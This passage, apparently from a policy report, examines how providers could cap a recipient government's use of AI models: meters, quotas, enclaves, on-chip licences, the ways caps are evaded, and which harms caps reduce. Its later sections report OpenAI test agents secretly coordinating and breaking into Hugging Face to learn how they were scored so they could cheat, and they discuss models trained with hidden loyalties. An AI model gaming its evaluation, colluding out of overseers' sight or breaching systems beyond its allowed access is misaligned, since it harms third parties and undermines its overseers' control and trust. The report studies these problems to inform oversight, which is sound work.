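Aguirre's plan would let an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if that proved safe, but doesn't specify how to measure the improvement. If the parties agreed on a formula in advance, they wouldn't have to renegotiate the limit each time algorithms improved. The formula's results would depend heavily on which tasks they chose for measuring improvement, and the agency would need to test the best system in secret use as well as those on sale.

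A copy cap needs revision whenever the recipient is about to receive a new model. The provider could give the old and new models the same tasks and compare how much one copy of each finishes in a day. If the new model finishes twice as much, 500 copies would do the work of the previous 1,000. A rise in tokens per task would not by itself justify more copies or a larger token quota. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that AI systems may use more computation either on the same task or because they take on larger tasks. A larger quota would restore the recipient's earlier output in the first case but increase it in the second.

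This comparison works only for tasks that both models can do. If the new model can design a virus and the old one cannot, the ratio is infinite, and no number of copies makes the two allowances equal. The provider then has to decide whether to share the new model at all before deciding how many copies to allow.

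## How can a limit be enforced on someone else's use?

To enforce a limit, a provider needs a meter that counts the recipient's use and a mechanism that blocks further use when the count reaches the limit. If the recipient uses the model over a network, the provider owns both. Both are harder to protect when the machines are in another country, and hardest to protect when the recipient owns the machines and can open them up.

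### Quotas over a network

Commercial providers already meter their customers closely. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company limits each customer's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, as well as its spending per month. In late November 2026, these were the standard limits for its Fable 5 models:

| Tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Spending per month |
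|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million | 300,000 | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 4 million | 800,000 | $200,000 |

Published quotas change quickly. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute in May, and its lowest standard tier now allows 4,000. New customers may start below that while they build up a history. A company can raise its quotas whenever it has more capacity to sell, so a government that wanted to use them as a cap would need the company to commit to fixed numbers.

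At 62 tokens per second, roughly the speed of Claude Fable 5.1, the Scale tier's limit of 800,000 output tokens a minute would let about 215 copies write continuously. Over a whole month, the $200,000 spending cap is much tighter. At an assumed price of $40 per million output tokens, it would buy 5 billion tokens, enough for about 31 copies writing continuously, even if the customer paid nothing for input. A provider could limit a recipient government's use in the same way, with a per-minute limit to restrain bursts and a monthly cap, counted in tokens instead of dollars, to restrain the total.

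Anthropic enforces the per-minute limits with a method that engineers call a token bucket. (These "tokens" are units of allowance, not pieces of text.) The server keeps an allowance for each customer, which refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each request draws it down, and once it runs out the server returns an error, usually with the number of seconds to wait. If the bucket holds B units and refills at r units per second, the most a customer can use in t seconds is:

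maximum use = B + r × t

Suppose a provider sets r at 50,000 output tokens per second, enough for 1,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each, and B at 500,000 tokens. The recipient could run at twice the permitted rate for ten seconds before emptying a full bucket. Over an hour, this would add less than 0.3% to the output permitted at rate r.

Anthropic's published limits for ordinary requests include neither a copy cap nor a speed cap, but a provider could add both in software. To cap copies, the provider's server would count the replies in progress and refuse new requests once the count reached the limit. To cap speed, the server could generate text at the usual speed and release it slowly, without any change to the model or the chips.

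### Identifying the recipient

Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* says that its limits apply to a whole organisation. This works only if Anthropic knows which accounts belong to the same organisation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari found that all four vendors authenticate their customers and can trace requests back to them. These measures fall short of banks' "know your customer" checks. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an earlier companion paper on controls over chips and data centres, describes an equivalent check for computing, in which the seller would find out who owns and runs the customer and what the computing is for. Each seller could do this fairly easily, but a customer turned away by one seller can go to another, or divide its work among several.

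Providers also don't keep full records for long. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Google keeps its equivalent for 90 days in its standard tier. In a dispute over a year's use, the two sides would need token counts kept longer than those logs. The counts could leave out the text, which many recipients would want deleted.

When the recipient is a government, the provider knows who it is dealing with but must still decide whose use counts towards the country's allowance, since ministries, universities and private contractors may all have their own accounts. They may also buy the same model from different sellers. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* explains that Anthropic manages the limits on the Claude Platform that Amazon's cloud division sells. Amazon publishes its own quotas for each model and region on Bedrock, its other service for such models. Enforcing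 a national cap would therefore require adding up the country's use on both services.

### When the machines are abroad

A provider may also run the model in a data centre in the recipient's country, often one that a separate cloud company operates. The operator can then help enforce the limit. For billing and fraud detection, it already records which chips a customer uses and for how many hours, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they draw. It can also suspend an account, allocate fewer chips or refuse to run an unlicensed model. Ansari rates both the records and the controls as deployable now.

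An auditor can compare these records with the provider's token counts. Suppose the provider's software reports that the recipient's 1,000 copies generated a total of 50,000 tokens per second. In the benchmark figures given earlier for Kimi K3, one B300 chip produced about 6,083 tokens per second at the same speed per copy, so this work should need about eight chips. If the operator's records show 80 chips busy all day, either the software is serving the model very inefficiently or most of the chips are doing something else.

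The other work might be training, which matters if the recipient has promised not to build a rival model. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. It was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Power use alone is a less reliable guide, because a climate simulation can look much like AI training.

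Ansari notes that vendors' regional records show where a service admitted and routed a request, but not which physical chips handled it. Inspectors can visit a building to check. No technical obstacle prevents such visits now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits proposed, which include short-notice visits and destroying some chips to examine them, are not yet practical.

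A 2023 US executive order gave cloud companies a related role, requiring them to verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. It was revoked in January 2025. The order showed that governments could write such duties into rules, but nobody tested the reports against customers who tried to mislead. Several countries may also have a claim over the same service. A user in one country may send a request to a company based in a second, which runs it in a third on chips designed in a fourth. If the recipient's government has legal power over the data centre, it may be able to order the operator to ignore the provider's limit.

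### A model in a locked box

Sealed weights are meant to work even when the provider can't trust the operator. In Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, the security company and a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology demonstrate how this could work. A "custodian", corresponding to the provider, leases a model to a "borrower", corresponding to the recipient. The borrower runs it on its own premises:

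1. The custodian ships the borrower a server whose Intel processor supports secure enclaves. The server doesn't contain the model yet.
2. The custodian starts a server of its own and sets the number of queries the borrower may make.
3. The enclave contacts the custodian and sends an attestation. This is cryptographic evidence of which program is inside the enclave and that the hardware is protecting its memory.
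4. The custodian checks the evidence, agrees on an encryption key with the enclave, and sends the model. On the borrower's side, only the enclave can unlock it.
5. The borrower sends a query. Before running it, the enclave checks with the custodian that some of the allowance is left.
6. If so, the enclave runs the model and returns the answer. If not, it refuses, and the custodian can decide whether to grant more queries.
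7. If the custodian shuts down its own server, the enclave refuses all later queries.

The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small medical imaging model, on an ordinary processor. It shows that the sequence works, but using it for a leading language model would require two major changes. First, the meter would have to count tokens, because one query to a language model may take a thousand times as much work as another. Second, the enclave would have to cover many AI chips working together. In April 2026, Ansari reported that Nvidia's enclaves for AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, although the company had indicated that a later generation would.

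The same design could enforce the other caps. The custodian sends the model only to enclaves it has checked, so it can control how many receive it and write a copy limit into each. It can enforce a speed cap by approving small instalments of tokens and timing them on its own clock.

Checking before every query makes the recipient dependent on a working connection. A cable fault or a diplomatic quarrel could stop a hospital's model. The provider could reduce this risk by approving a week's use at a time, but the recipient could then keep running the model for up to a week after the provider withdrew permission. For the recipient with 1,000 copies at 50 tokens per second, a week's allowance is about 30 billion tokens.

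A broken enclave also does far more damage than an evaded quota. A provider whose quota is evaded loses some tokens and can fix the problem, but a recipient that gets the weights out of an enclave can run the model without limit from then on. Ansari calls the history of Intel's enclaves cautionary, because researchers have repeatedly found ways to defeat their protection. A provider might therefore use enclaves only for models it could tolerate losing, and keep its best ones in its own buildings.

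### Limits inside the chip

A limit built into the chip would apply whichever model the recipient ran. The metered licences described earlier work this way. The chip keeps its own allowance of computation and needs outside contact only to get a new licence, whereas Mithril Security's design depends on outside contact every day.

Ansari compares three ways of building the meter. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip can't work without. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Each block checks the signature on a new licence against a key fixed in the chip at manufacture, and a fresh random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The design has no single point of failure, but every block is exposed on the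 chip's surface.

Another design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. The case is easier to harden against tampering, but everything entering or leaving the chip has to pass through the guard, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters already on the H100, which track operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Nvidia built these counters for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest of the three against a determined owner.

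In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. A copy that normally writes 50 tokens per second would write one every two seconds if its speed fell in proportion. An expired licence would therefore act as a harsh speed cap, although a recipient with many chips could still do some slow, bulk work.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. A firmware update might add a simpler licence check to some existing chips sooner, but the check would offer little protection against an owner who tampers with the hardware. All these meters count operations instead of tokens, so the limits they enforce loosen as software improves,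 like any cap on FLOP.

### Which chips may connect

Another proposal fixes the group of chips, or "pod", within which data can travel quickly. One version would limit traffic with chips outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. It is mainly meant to stop people from assembling clusters large enough to train leading models. Ansari reports a serious objection, which is that newer training methods need much less communication, and start-ups have already used them to train models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents.

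This objection matters less if the aim is to cap speed, as Aguirre proposes, because the size of the pod would still set a rough ceiling on how fast a copy could run. Limiting pod size would not cap the number of copies, because a recipient with 100 pods could run separate copies in each. Chips with such limits built in don't exist yet, and Ansari rates them as speculative. Limiting cluster size with external network equipment is closer to use, but the building's owner could change that equipment more easily than the chips.

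### Rules that can change

A limit fixed in silicon would soon become outdated as software improves. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" for AI chips, which include the sealed guard processor described above. An outline from the previous month, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), suggests loading a certified software layer that can check a changing set of rules, such as limits on the type and size of computations. Several governments would agree on the rules. If the chip can prove that it complies, countries may have less need for central chip registries or human inspectors.

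If someone breaks into the sealed case, the guard is supposed to erase its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. Ansari quotes the designers as "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they warn that early versions may have to be less secure and use simpler rules. High physical security could take several years.

Requiring several governments to sign each licence could stop any one of them from switching off another's chips. No prototype of such shared control exists, and its designers would have to decide whether the chips keep running when a government fails to answer. A government that doesn't answer can halt everyone's work if the chips stop, or defeat the limit if they keep running.

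### Tying a model to approved machines

A provider could also release the key to its weights only to particular chips in particular places. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key built in at the factory. To check its location, trusted servers would send it a challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

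maximum distance = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and dividing by two accounts for the return trip. A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 600 kilometres. It is hard to make a chip seem closer than it is, though a slow network can make it seem farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

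Location checks can also help honest owners. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that owners could use the results as evidence that they haven't passed restricted chips to someone else, which would make export rules less burdensome. The OPAQUE scheme mentioned earlier ties weights to approved machines, but its demonstration used synthetic evidence, so it doesn't show that real chips would resist a hostile owner.

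| Mechanism | What it could limit | Ansari's rating of its readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas over a network | Requests, tokens and spending | Currently deployable |
| Cloud records and access controls | Chips and hours of use | Currently deployable |
| Enclave | Whatever the sealed program counts | Near-term for inference; treaty-grade protection on AI chips requires research |
| On-chip meters and licences | Operations | Requires research |
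| Limits on connections | Speed of each copy | Speculative on the chip; near-term with outside equipment |
| Flexible hardware guarantees | Whatever the agreed rules cover | Requires research |
| Location checks | Where a chip may be used | Near-term in software |

### Would any of this stop a government?

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rated how close twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models are to deployment. "Currently deployable" means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product. "Near-term" means about two to three more years of work, and "requires R&D" means about five to ten. When sources disagreed or Ansari was unsure, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

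Ansari rated fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as currently deployable. But a mechanism that works well against ordinary customers can still fail against a hostile government, so Ansari also rated whether each one could withstand opponents with low, medium or high capability in four roles: the developer of the model, the organisation that runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it.

| Opponent | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
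|---|---|
| User with low capability | 13 |
| User with medium capability | 6 |
| User with high capability, such as an intelligence service | 3 |
| State that runs the model itself | 0 |

Ansari rated seventeen mechanisms inadequate against a state that runs the model itself, and three partly effective: enclaves, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and rate limits. Rate limits got this rating because a state that wants to work at commercial scale must still go through a provider's service. But a state that already has usable weights and enough chips of its own can run the model outside the provider's quota, so the rating looks generous for throttled sharing.

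These judgements are drawn from documents, not from attacks on working systems, but they still support keeping the model on the provider's machines whenever the recipient is a capable state. Such a state may still manage to use more than its share, but the provider can see the traffic and cut off access.

When the recipient must hold the machines, Ansari argues for equipment that reveals tampering rather than equipment that nobody can break, much as nuclear inspectors aim to detect cheating. That standard is more realistic, but it makes a limit depend on what happens after detection. A provider that discovers a broken seal can withhold future licences and better models, but it can't take back weights that the recipient has already extracted.

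### Pooled accounts, stolen weights and distillation

A recipient can get around a quota by spreading its use across many accounts that appear unrelated. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had made 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily make. A limit on each account would do little to stop this unless the provider could tell that the accounts were working together.

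Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the limit. Mithril Security observes that when a company installs an unprotected model on a customer's machines, the customer can extract the weights "with relative ease". Keeping the weights in the provider's own data centre avoids this, but the limit is then only as strong as the provider's defences against hackers and disloyal staff.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that researchers commonly use this method to create training data, and that AI companies largely accept it as long as nobody uses the results to compete with them. A provider may be unable to tell a request for training data from a request for help.

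In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of doing this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the firms had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said Moonshot, for example, had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy.

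China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral, common technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power and data. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against the firms. The foreign ministry also dismissed the claims as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). In Xinhua's account, the commerce ministry defends distillation more than it denies that the six firms did it.

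If the agencies' figures are about right, an ordinary throttle would not prevent distillation. The recipient with 1,000 copies gets 4.32 billion tokens a day, so it could collect billions of tokens in a day or two. Cutting its allowance to a tenth would extend this to a few weeks at most. A quota tight enough to make distillation impractical would also prevent most of the work the recipient wanted the model for.

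The recipient can then run the distilled model on its own chips, where the provider's cap doesn't apply. A Reuters investigation carried by Aaj TV, *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*, reports that researchers linked to the Chinese military widely use distillation to make smaller, specialised models that they can run locally. These models can be useful for one military task without matching the original at everything.

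Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argues that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation. To counter distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for accounts that use their full allowance immediately, compare subscriptions with actual use, and share what they learn with one another. They also advise subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altering answers is awkward for throttled sharing, because a wrongly suspected recipient would get worse answers than the provider had promised and might never find out.

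### What can an honest recipient check?

A recipient has reason to distrust the meter, because the provider might overcount tokens, slow the service below the agreed speed or quietly substitute a weaker model.

The recipient can time the model and see most of the usage count. Anthropic includes the customer's limit, the amount left and the time when the allowance will be full again with each reply. The vendors also report how many tokens the model read and wrote for each request. The recipient can keep its own tally of the text it sends and receives, and compare it with the vendor's figures every month.

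The recipient of a provider's token count can't check the part that covers hidden reasoning. OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic offers settings that summarise or omit it. If a provider reports that a model wrote 20,000 hidden tokens before a 200-token answer, the recipient has to trust the provider for 99% of the count. The two sides could instead count only visible text, or let an independent auditor see a random sample of the full records.

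The use of a weaker model is harder to detect. None of the four vendors Ansari examined offers customers proof, through its ordinary service, of which model produced an answer. Mathematical proofs of this kind work for small models but take far too much computation for the largest. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning, which lets each company's system recognise its own output, but outsiders can't use the signatures to check the company.

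The recipient can still test the model statistically. If a model answers a share p of n test questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. A fall to 70% the next month would be far too large to be chance, but a fall to 79% could easily be. The recipient should keep the questions secret and mix them with ordinary work, since a provider that recognised the test could use its best model only for the test questions.

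A quota also doesn't guarantee any service. Anthropic describes its limits as maximum allowed usage, "not guaranteed minimums", so a customer may get less when demand is high. Amazon and Google sell reserved capacity to customers who need more certainty. A recipient government could ask for a similar guaranteed minimum alongside the cap, and measure whether the provider was meeting it.

Sealed weights could make the meter easier to check, because both the provider and the recipient can use attestation. If the provider publishes the program that runs inside the enclave, the recipient's engineers can read how it counts and then confirm that the enclave on their premises is running that exact program.

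## Which dangers does a limit reduce, and which does it leave?

Even a limit that nobody can evade reduces only some dangers. It helps when a harm requires the model to do a lot of work or to work quickly, but it does very little when one good answer is enough to cause the harm.

| What the harm needs | Example | Effect of a tenfold lower speed | Effect of a tenfold smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|
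| One good answer | A missing step in making a weapon | A delay of minutes or hours | Almost none |
| Many answers | Mass fraud, surveillance, wide searches for software flaws | A tenth as much, unless the recipient adds copies | About a tenth as much |
| An answer before someone else acts | Exploiting a flaw before users install the fix | May prevent the harm | Little, if one copy can do the work |

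Forethought similarly argues that reviewing a model's logs afterwards helps much only if a person seeking power needs many bad responses. In a military system, one bad response could be enough for a catastrophe. To prevent harms like this, a provider has to rely on refusals, vetting its customers, or not sharing the model.

The length of an answer is a poor guide to whether a throttle can delay it. A weapon maker may need a known fact that the model can recall in a sentence, or the solution to an open problem that takes a billion tokens of research. A throttle can delay that research even if the result fits on one page.

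When a harm grows with volume, a tenfold cut may still allow far too much of it. If a fraudulent message takes 500 tokens, the recipient with 1,000 copies at 50 tokens per second could write 8.64 million messages a day. After a tenfold cut, it could write 864,000, still more than any gang of people could. Persuading people through conversation takes more tokens. At 5,000 tokens per voter, the same recipient could talk to ten million voters in 12 days before the cut and 116 days after it, which is longer than many election campaigns.

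Surveillance consists mostly of reading, so a cap on written text would hardly restrict it. To scan 1,000 tokens of messages from each of ten million people, a model would read 10 billion tokens, but it could write only 10 million by answering "yes" or "no" for each person. That is about 2% of even the reduced daily allowance of 432 million tokens. These calculations cover only the volume of text, not how many people a model's messages would deceive or persuade.

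### Searching software for flaws

Wide searches for software flaws are the best-measured case of harm by volume. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used a new model to look for unknown flaws. They gave each copy a program's source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. To keep the copies from finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each one a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws.

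A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

A tenth of the budget would have allowed 100 runs. A random 100 would have had a 10% chance of including the successful one, and the ranking of files would have improved those odds. They would probably also have produced a few of the other findings. An attacker who can use any serious flaw therefore loses less from the cut than a defender who has to find and fix every one.

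The quality of the model mattered more than a tenfold difference in the number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues asked an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same test. With a tenth of the attempts, it would have succeeded about 18 times, still nine times the older model's total. A provider worried mainly about such attacks would do better to withhold the new model than to throttle it.

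Speed matters more once a flaw becomes public. When a software maker publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the weakness is, and they can exploit it on any machine that hasn't been updated. Mythos Preview turned a report of a known Linux flaw into a working attack in half a day, for under $1,000. A tenfold speed cap would have stretched this to as much as five days, and many more owners would have updated by then. During a live intrusion, slower copies hurt the defender more, but after a fix is published, the defender's delay comes mostly from waiting for people to install it, which the cap doesn't affect.

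### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way for a computer to check who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition to become a US standard, where it survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, then found a much faster way to recover the secret key. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model use.

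The attack effectively halves the key's strength. Straznickas and Weis calculate in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that it reduces the work needed to break HAWK-512 from 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸. That is still far beyond any computer, but they recovered keys for a smaller test version in a few hours on one server. HAWK was not yet in use, and it left the competition on 29 July, the day after the announcement, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026).

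The effect of a throttle on the HAWK work would have depended on how many copies ran at once. Anthropic mentions several agents working together, but neither its announcement nor the main text of the paper gives a number. A second result in the announcement allows an estimate. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher, at about the same cost as the HAWK work. It used a billion output tokens over roughly a week, an average of about 1,650 tokens per second, or 33 copies at 50 tokens per second. If the HAWK work used as many tokens per dollar, it would have needed about 93 such copies for 60 hours. This is a rough guess, because the two projects may have differed in how much text the agents read and how long they waited for experiments.

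With a tenfold speed cap, the HAWK attack would have taken at most 600 hours, or 25 days. The agents also ran computer experiments, which a cap on tokens would not slow. If these experiments took up half of the original time, the capped attack would have taken 330 hours, or about two weeks. Either duration would have fitted easily into the two-year review.

A tenfold smaller budget is harder to assess, because Anthropic describes one successful search and gives no count of failed ones. Suppose each dollar had the same small chance of producing the discovery, with one success per $100,000 on average. The chance of success with a budget of b dollars would then be:

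P = 1 − e^(−b / 100,000)

This gives 63% for $100,000 and 9.5% for $10,000. Real research is less like a lottery, since later work builds on earlier work, but the number of agents seems to have mattered. One agent wrongly rejected the key idea as infeasible, and a second found a way to use it. A smaller team might have dropped the idea.

But if the smaller budget were renewed every month, the recipient could have spent $100,000 in ten months. The quotas in the earlier examples would have delayed the recipient even less. With 4.32 billion tokens a day, a recipient could generate a billion tokens in under six hours. With a tenth of that allowance, it would take a little over two days. A cap meant to prevent this kind of discovery would have to be far tighter.

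The finished attack is an ordinary program that runs without the model, so throttling the model cannot slow its use. Others might have found the attack without Mythos Preview. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and extends tools that were already well known.

### When the agents themselves cause harm

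In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for the evaluation group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, many of which were accidentally impossible to solve. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of these joined the break-in. They seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

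The agents belonged to the developer, so a cap on outside recipients would not have affected them, but the case still shows how the number and speed of agents affect oversight. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is about 719,000 for 1,200 agents and 7,140 for 120. Fewer agents would have had fewer chances to discover one another and fewer partners to divide the work with.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents probably could not have reached alone. For example, some agents risked ruining their own exercise by running experiments to give the others information. The investigators couldn't tell how much the coordination helped overall, and the agents never found a general way to cheat in the period studied. If OpenAI had launched a tenth as many agents and the same share had made contact, the group would still have had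 about 120 members. That is more than twice the number that had gathered within a few hours of the first message, so the cut might have weakened the effort without preventing it.

Slower agents would have given OpenAI more time to respond. About two and a half days passed between the first message on the main board and the discovery of a way into Hugging Face's systems. At a tenth of the speed, this could have taken 25 days. But extra time helps only if someone uses it, and OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the activity leading up to the breach to May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June.

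A slower attack can also be harder to notice. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions spanning five days, or roughly 150 an hour. If a limit cut that rate to 15 an hour, a security team could examine the actions by hand, but it might miss them among ordinary traffic.

The clearest benefit of running fewer copies would be that investigators have fewer transcripts to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 5 tokens per second would need about 72,000 hours, or 36 working years, to read them all. A tenth as many would still take more than three working years. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which sometimes missed data or took a misleadingly charitable view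 of what the other agents had done.

A speed cap could make live human supervision possible. A person can't follow a copy that writes 50 tokens per second, but could just about keep up with one writing 5. Watching 1,200 copies this way would take 1,200 people on every shift, so human supervision would also need a tight cap on copies. OpenAI is instead putting more computing power into automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. If monitoring counted towards a throttled recipient's allowance, the recipient would have less left for useful work, so a provider should probably not count it.

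### Could throttled access help people resist a seizure of power?

Forethought attributes the danger of AI-enabled coups to systems that are "numerous, fast, and skilled". A throttle reduces the number and speed of these systems but not their skill.

Forethought expects access to the strongest AI systems to become more exclusive, so rival groups may be less able to keep one another in check than if everyone had them. Fewer organisations will be able to afford the best models, the first to automate AI research could pull far ahead, and a government might merge the remaining projects into one. Inside a project, managers might keep dangerous capabilities from most staff while executives or a head of state demanded them for themselves. Once AI systems did the research, few human researchers would need access.

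Leaders could also assign more computing power to their own work. Forethought cites OpenAI's o1, which scored about 20% on a mathematics competition when it used little computation per problem and about 80% when it used much more. Two people with the same model can therefore have very different capabilities, and a tight compute cap on one of them widens the gap.

Whether throttled access is enough for everyone else depends on what they need to do. A legislator who wants to know whether an emergency decree is legal, or what the president might do next, needs good advice and only a few copies of the model, so a cap hinders them very little.

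Auditors have a harder job, because they may have to find objectives hidden in a model. Forethought worries that a project's leaders could build "secret loyalties" into a model, so that it appeared to serve its users while working for someone else. In an experiment it cites, four teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. More copies might not have helped the fourth team much. Access over a network, where throttling is easiest, normally lets a recipient only ask questions, so auditors would need a different kind of access as well as a bigger quota.

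Whether defenders find security flaws before a would-be usurper does depends on how many attempts each side can make. Suppose the usurper makes enough attempts to have a 63% chance of finding a particular flaw in a military system. Defenders with a tenth as many attempts have a 9.5% chance, so there is a 57% chance that the usurper finds it and they don't. With equal numbers of attempts, this falls to 23%. Defenders with few copies of the model would fall even further behind if the usurper used AI to develop new weapons.

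Throttled access gives people a fair chance of noticing and understanding an attempt to seize power, but not of matching it. Noticing may be enough if the people who notice can still go to court, command troops or shut down a data centre.

A cap can also restrict the leader of a recipient government, who might want to replace officials and soldiers with obedient AI systems. By Epoch AI's conversions, 1,000 copies do the work of 540 to 18,000 people, too few to replace the civil service of a large country. They could still help plan a coup, and Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

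### Costs to defenders, researchers and patients

How much a cap slows people with good aims depends on how much of their work is held up by the model's speed. In April 2026, that speed held up very little of the work of defenders searching for software flaws. Carlini and colleagues had human experts check serious findings before reporting them, and software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Most of those flaws would have remained unpatched even if the search had been slower. A cap would delay defenders more if models took over more of the checking and patching.

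Cryptography research was in a similar position. Mythos Preview found the improved AES attack in a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. Slowing the model tenfold would have lengthened the whole project from about five weeks to at most 14. The HAWK attack needed much less checking because anyone could run it and see whether it recovered the key. That test would also be enough for a criminal, so slow human review delays honest research more than it delays crime.

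Safety researchers can need very large quotas for short periods. OpenAI raised the Hugging Face investigators' limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 180 million, then to 400 million. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits in six days and called the increases very helpful. OpenAI also gave them more transcripts on later visits, so it is unclear from the records how much of the improvement came from the tenfold higher limit. Under the original limit, they would have had to take longer or investigate less deeply.

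A speed cap would hardly slow drug trials, but a small quota would hurt medical services that deal with every patient. Suppose a health service wants a model to check two million prescriptions a day, at 2,000 tokens each. That takes 4 billion tokens, nearly all of the example recipient's 4.32 billion. After a tenfold cut, the service could check only about one in ten prescriptions. It could start with the riskiest drugs and patients, but would still miss some dangerous errors in the rest.

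### Exemptions

Providers already make exceptions for some users. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to a small group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could secure important software before similar models spread. Anthropic (2026) says that the programme now has three tiers of access to the company's most capable models, and that security teams can apply for the tier that suits their work. A provider could handle requests for larger quotas in a similar way.

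Finding software flaws to fix takes the same work as finding flaws to exploit, until the last step. Forethought therefore recommends that several parties monitor defensive hacking, so that nobody can keep a discovery secret. If a state receives an exemption to defend its networks, the agency that does this work may also attack other countries' networks, and it could use the exemption for those attacks too. The provider could limit the larger quota to software that the agency itself runs, and require it to report each flaw to the software's maker. The agency could still exploit a flaw before reporting it, especially if its rivals run the same software.

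Medical exemptions are easier to police because checking prescriptions looks nothing like hacking. A provider could give a hospital service its own account, with a large quota and filters that block unrelated requests. But filters can also get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI's filters for hacking content kept the Hugging Face investigators from working properly until OpenAI switched them off.

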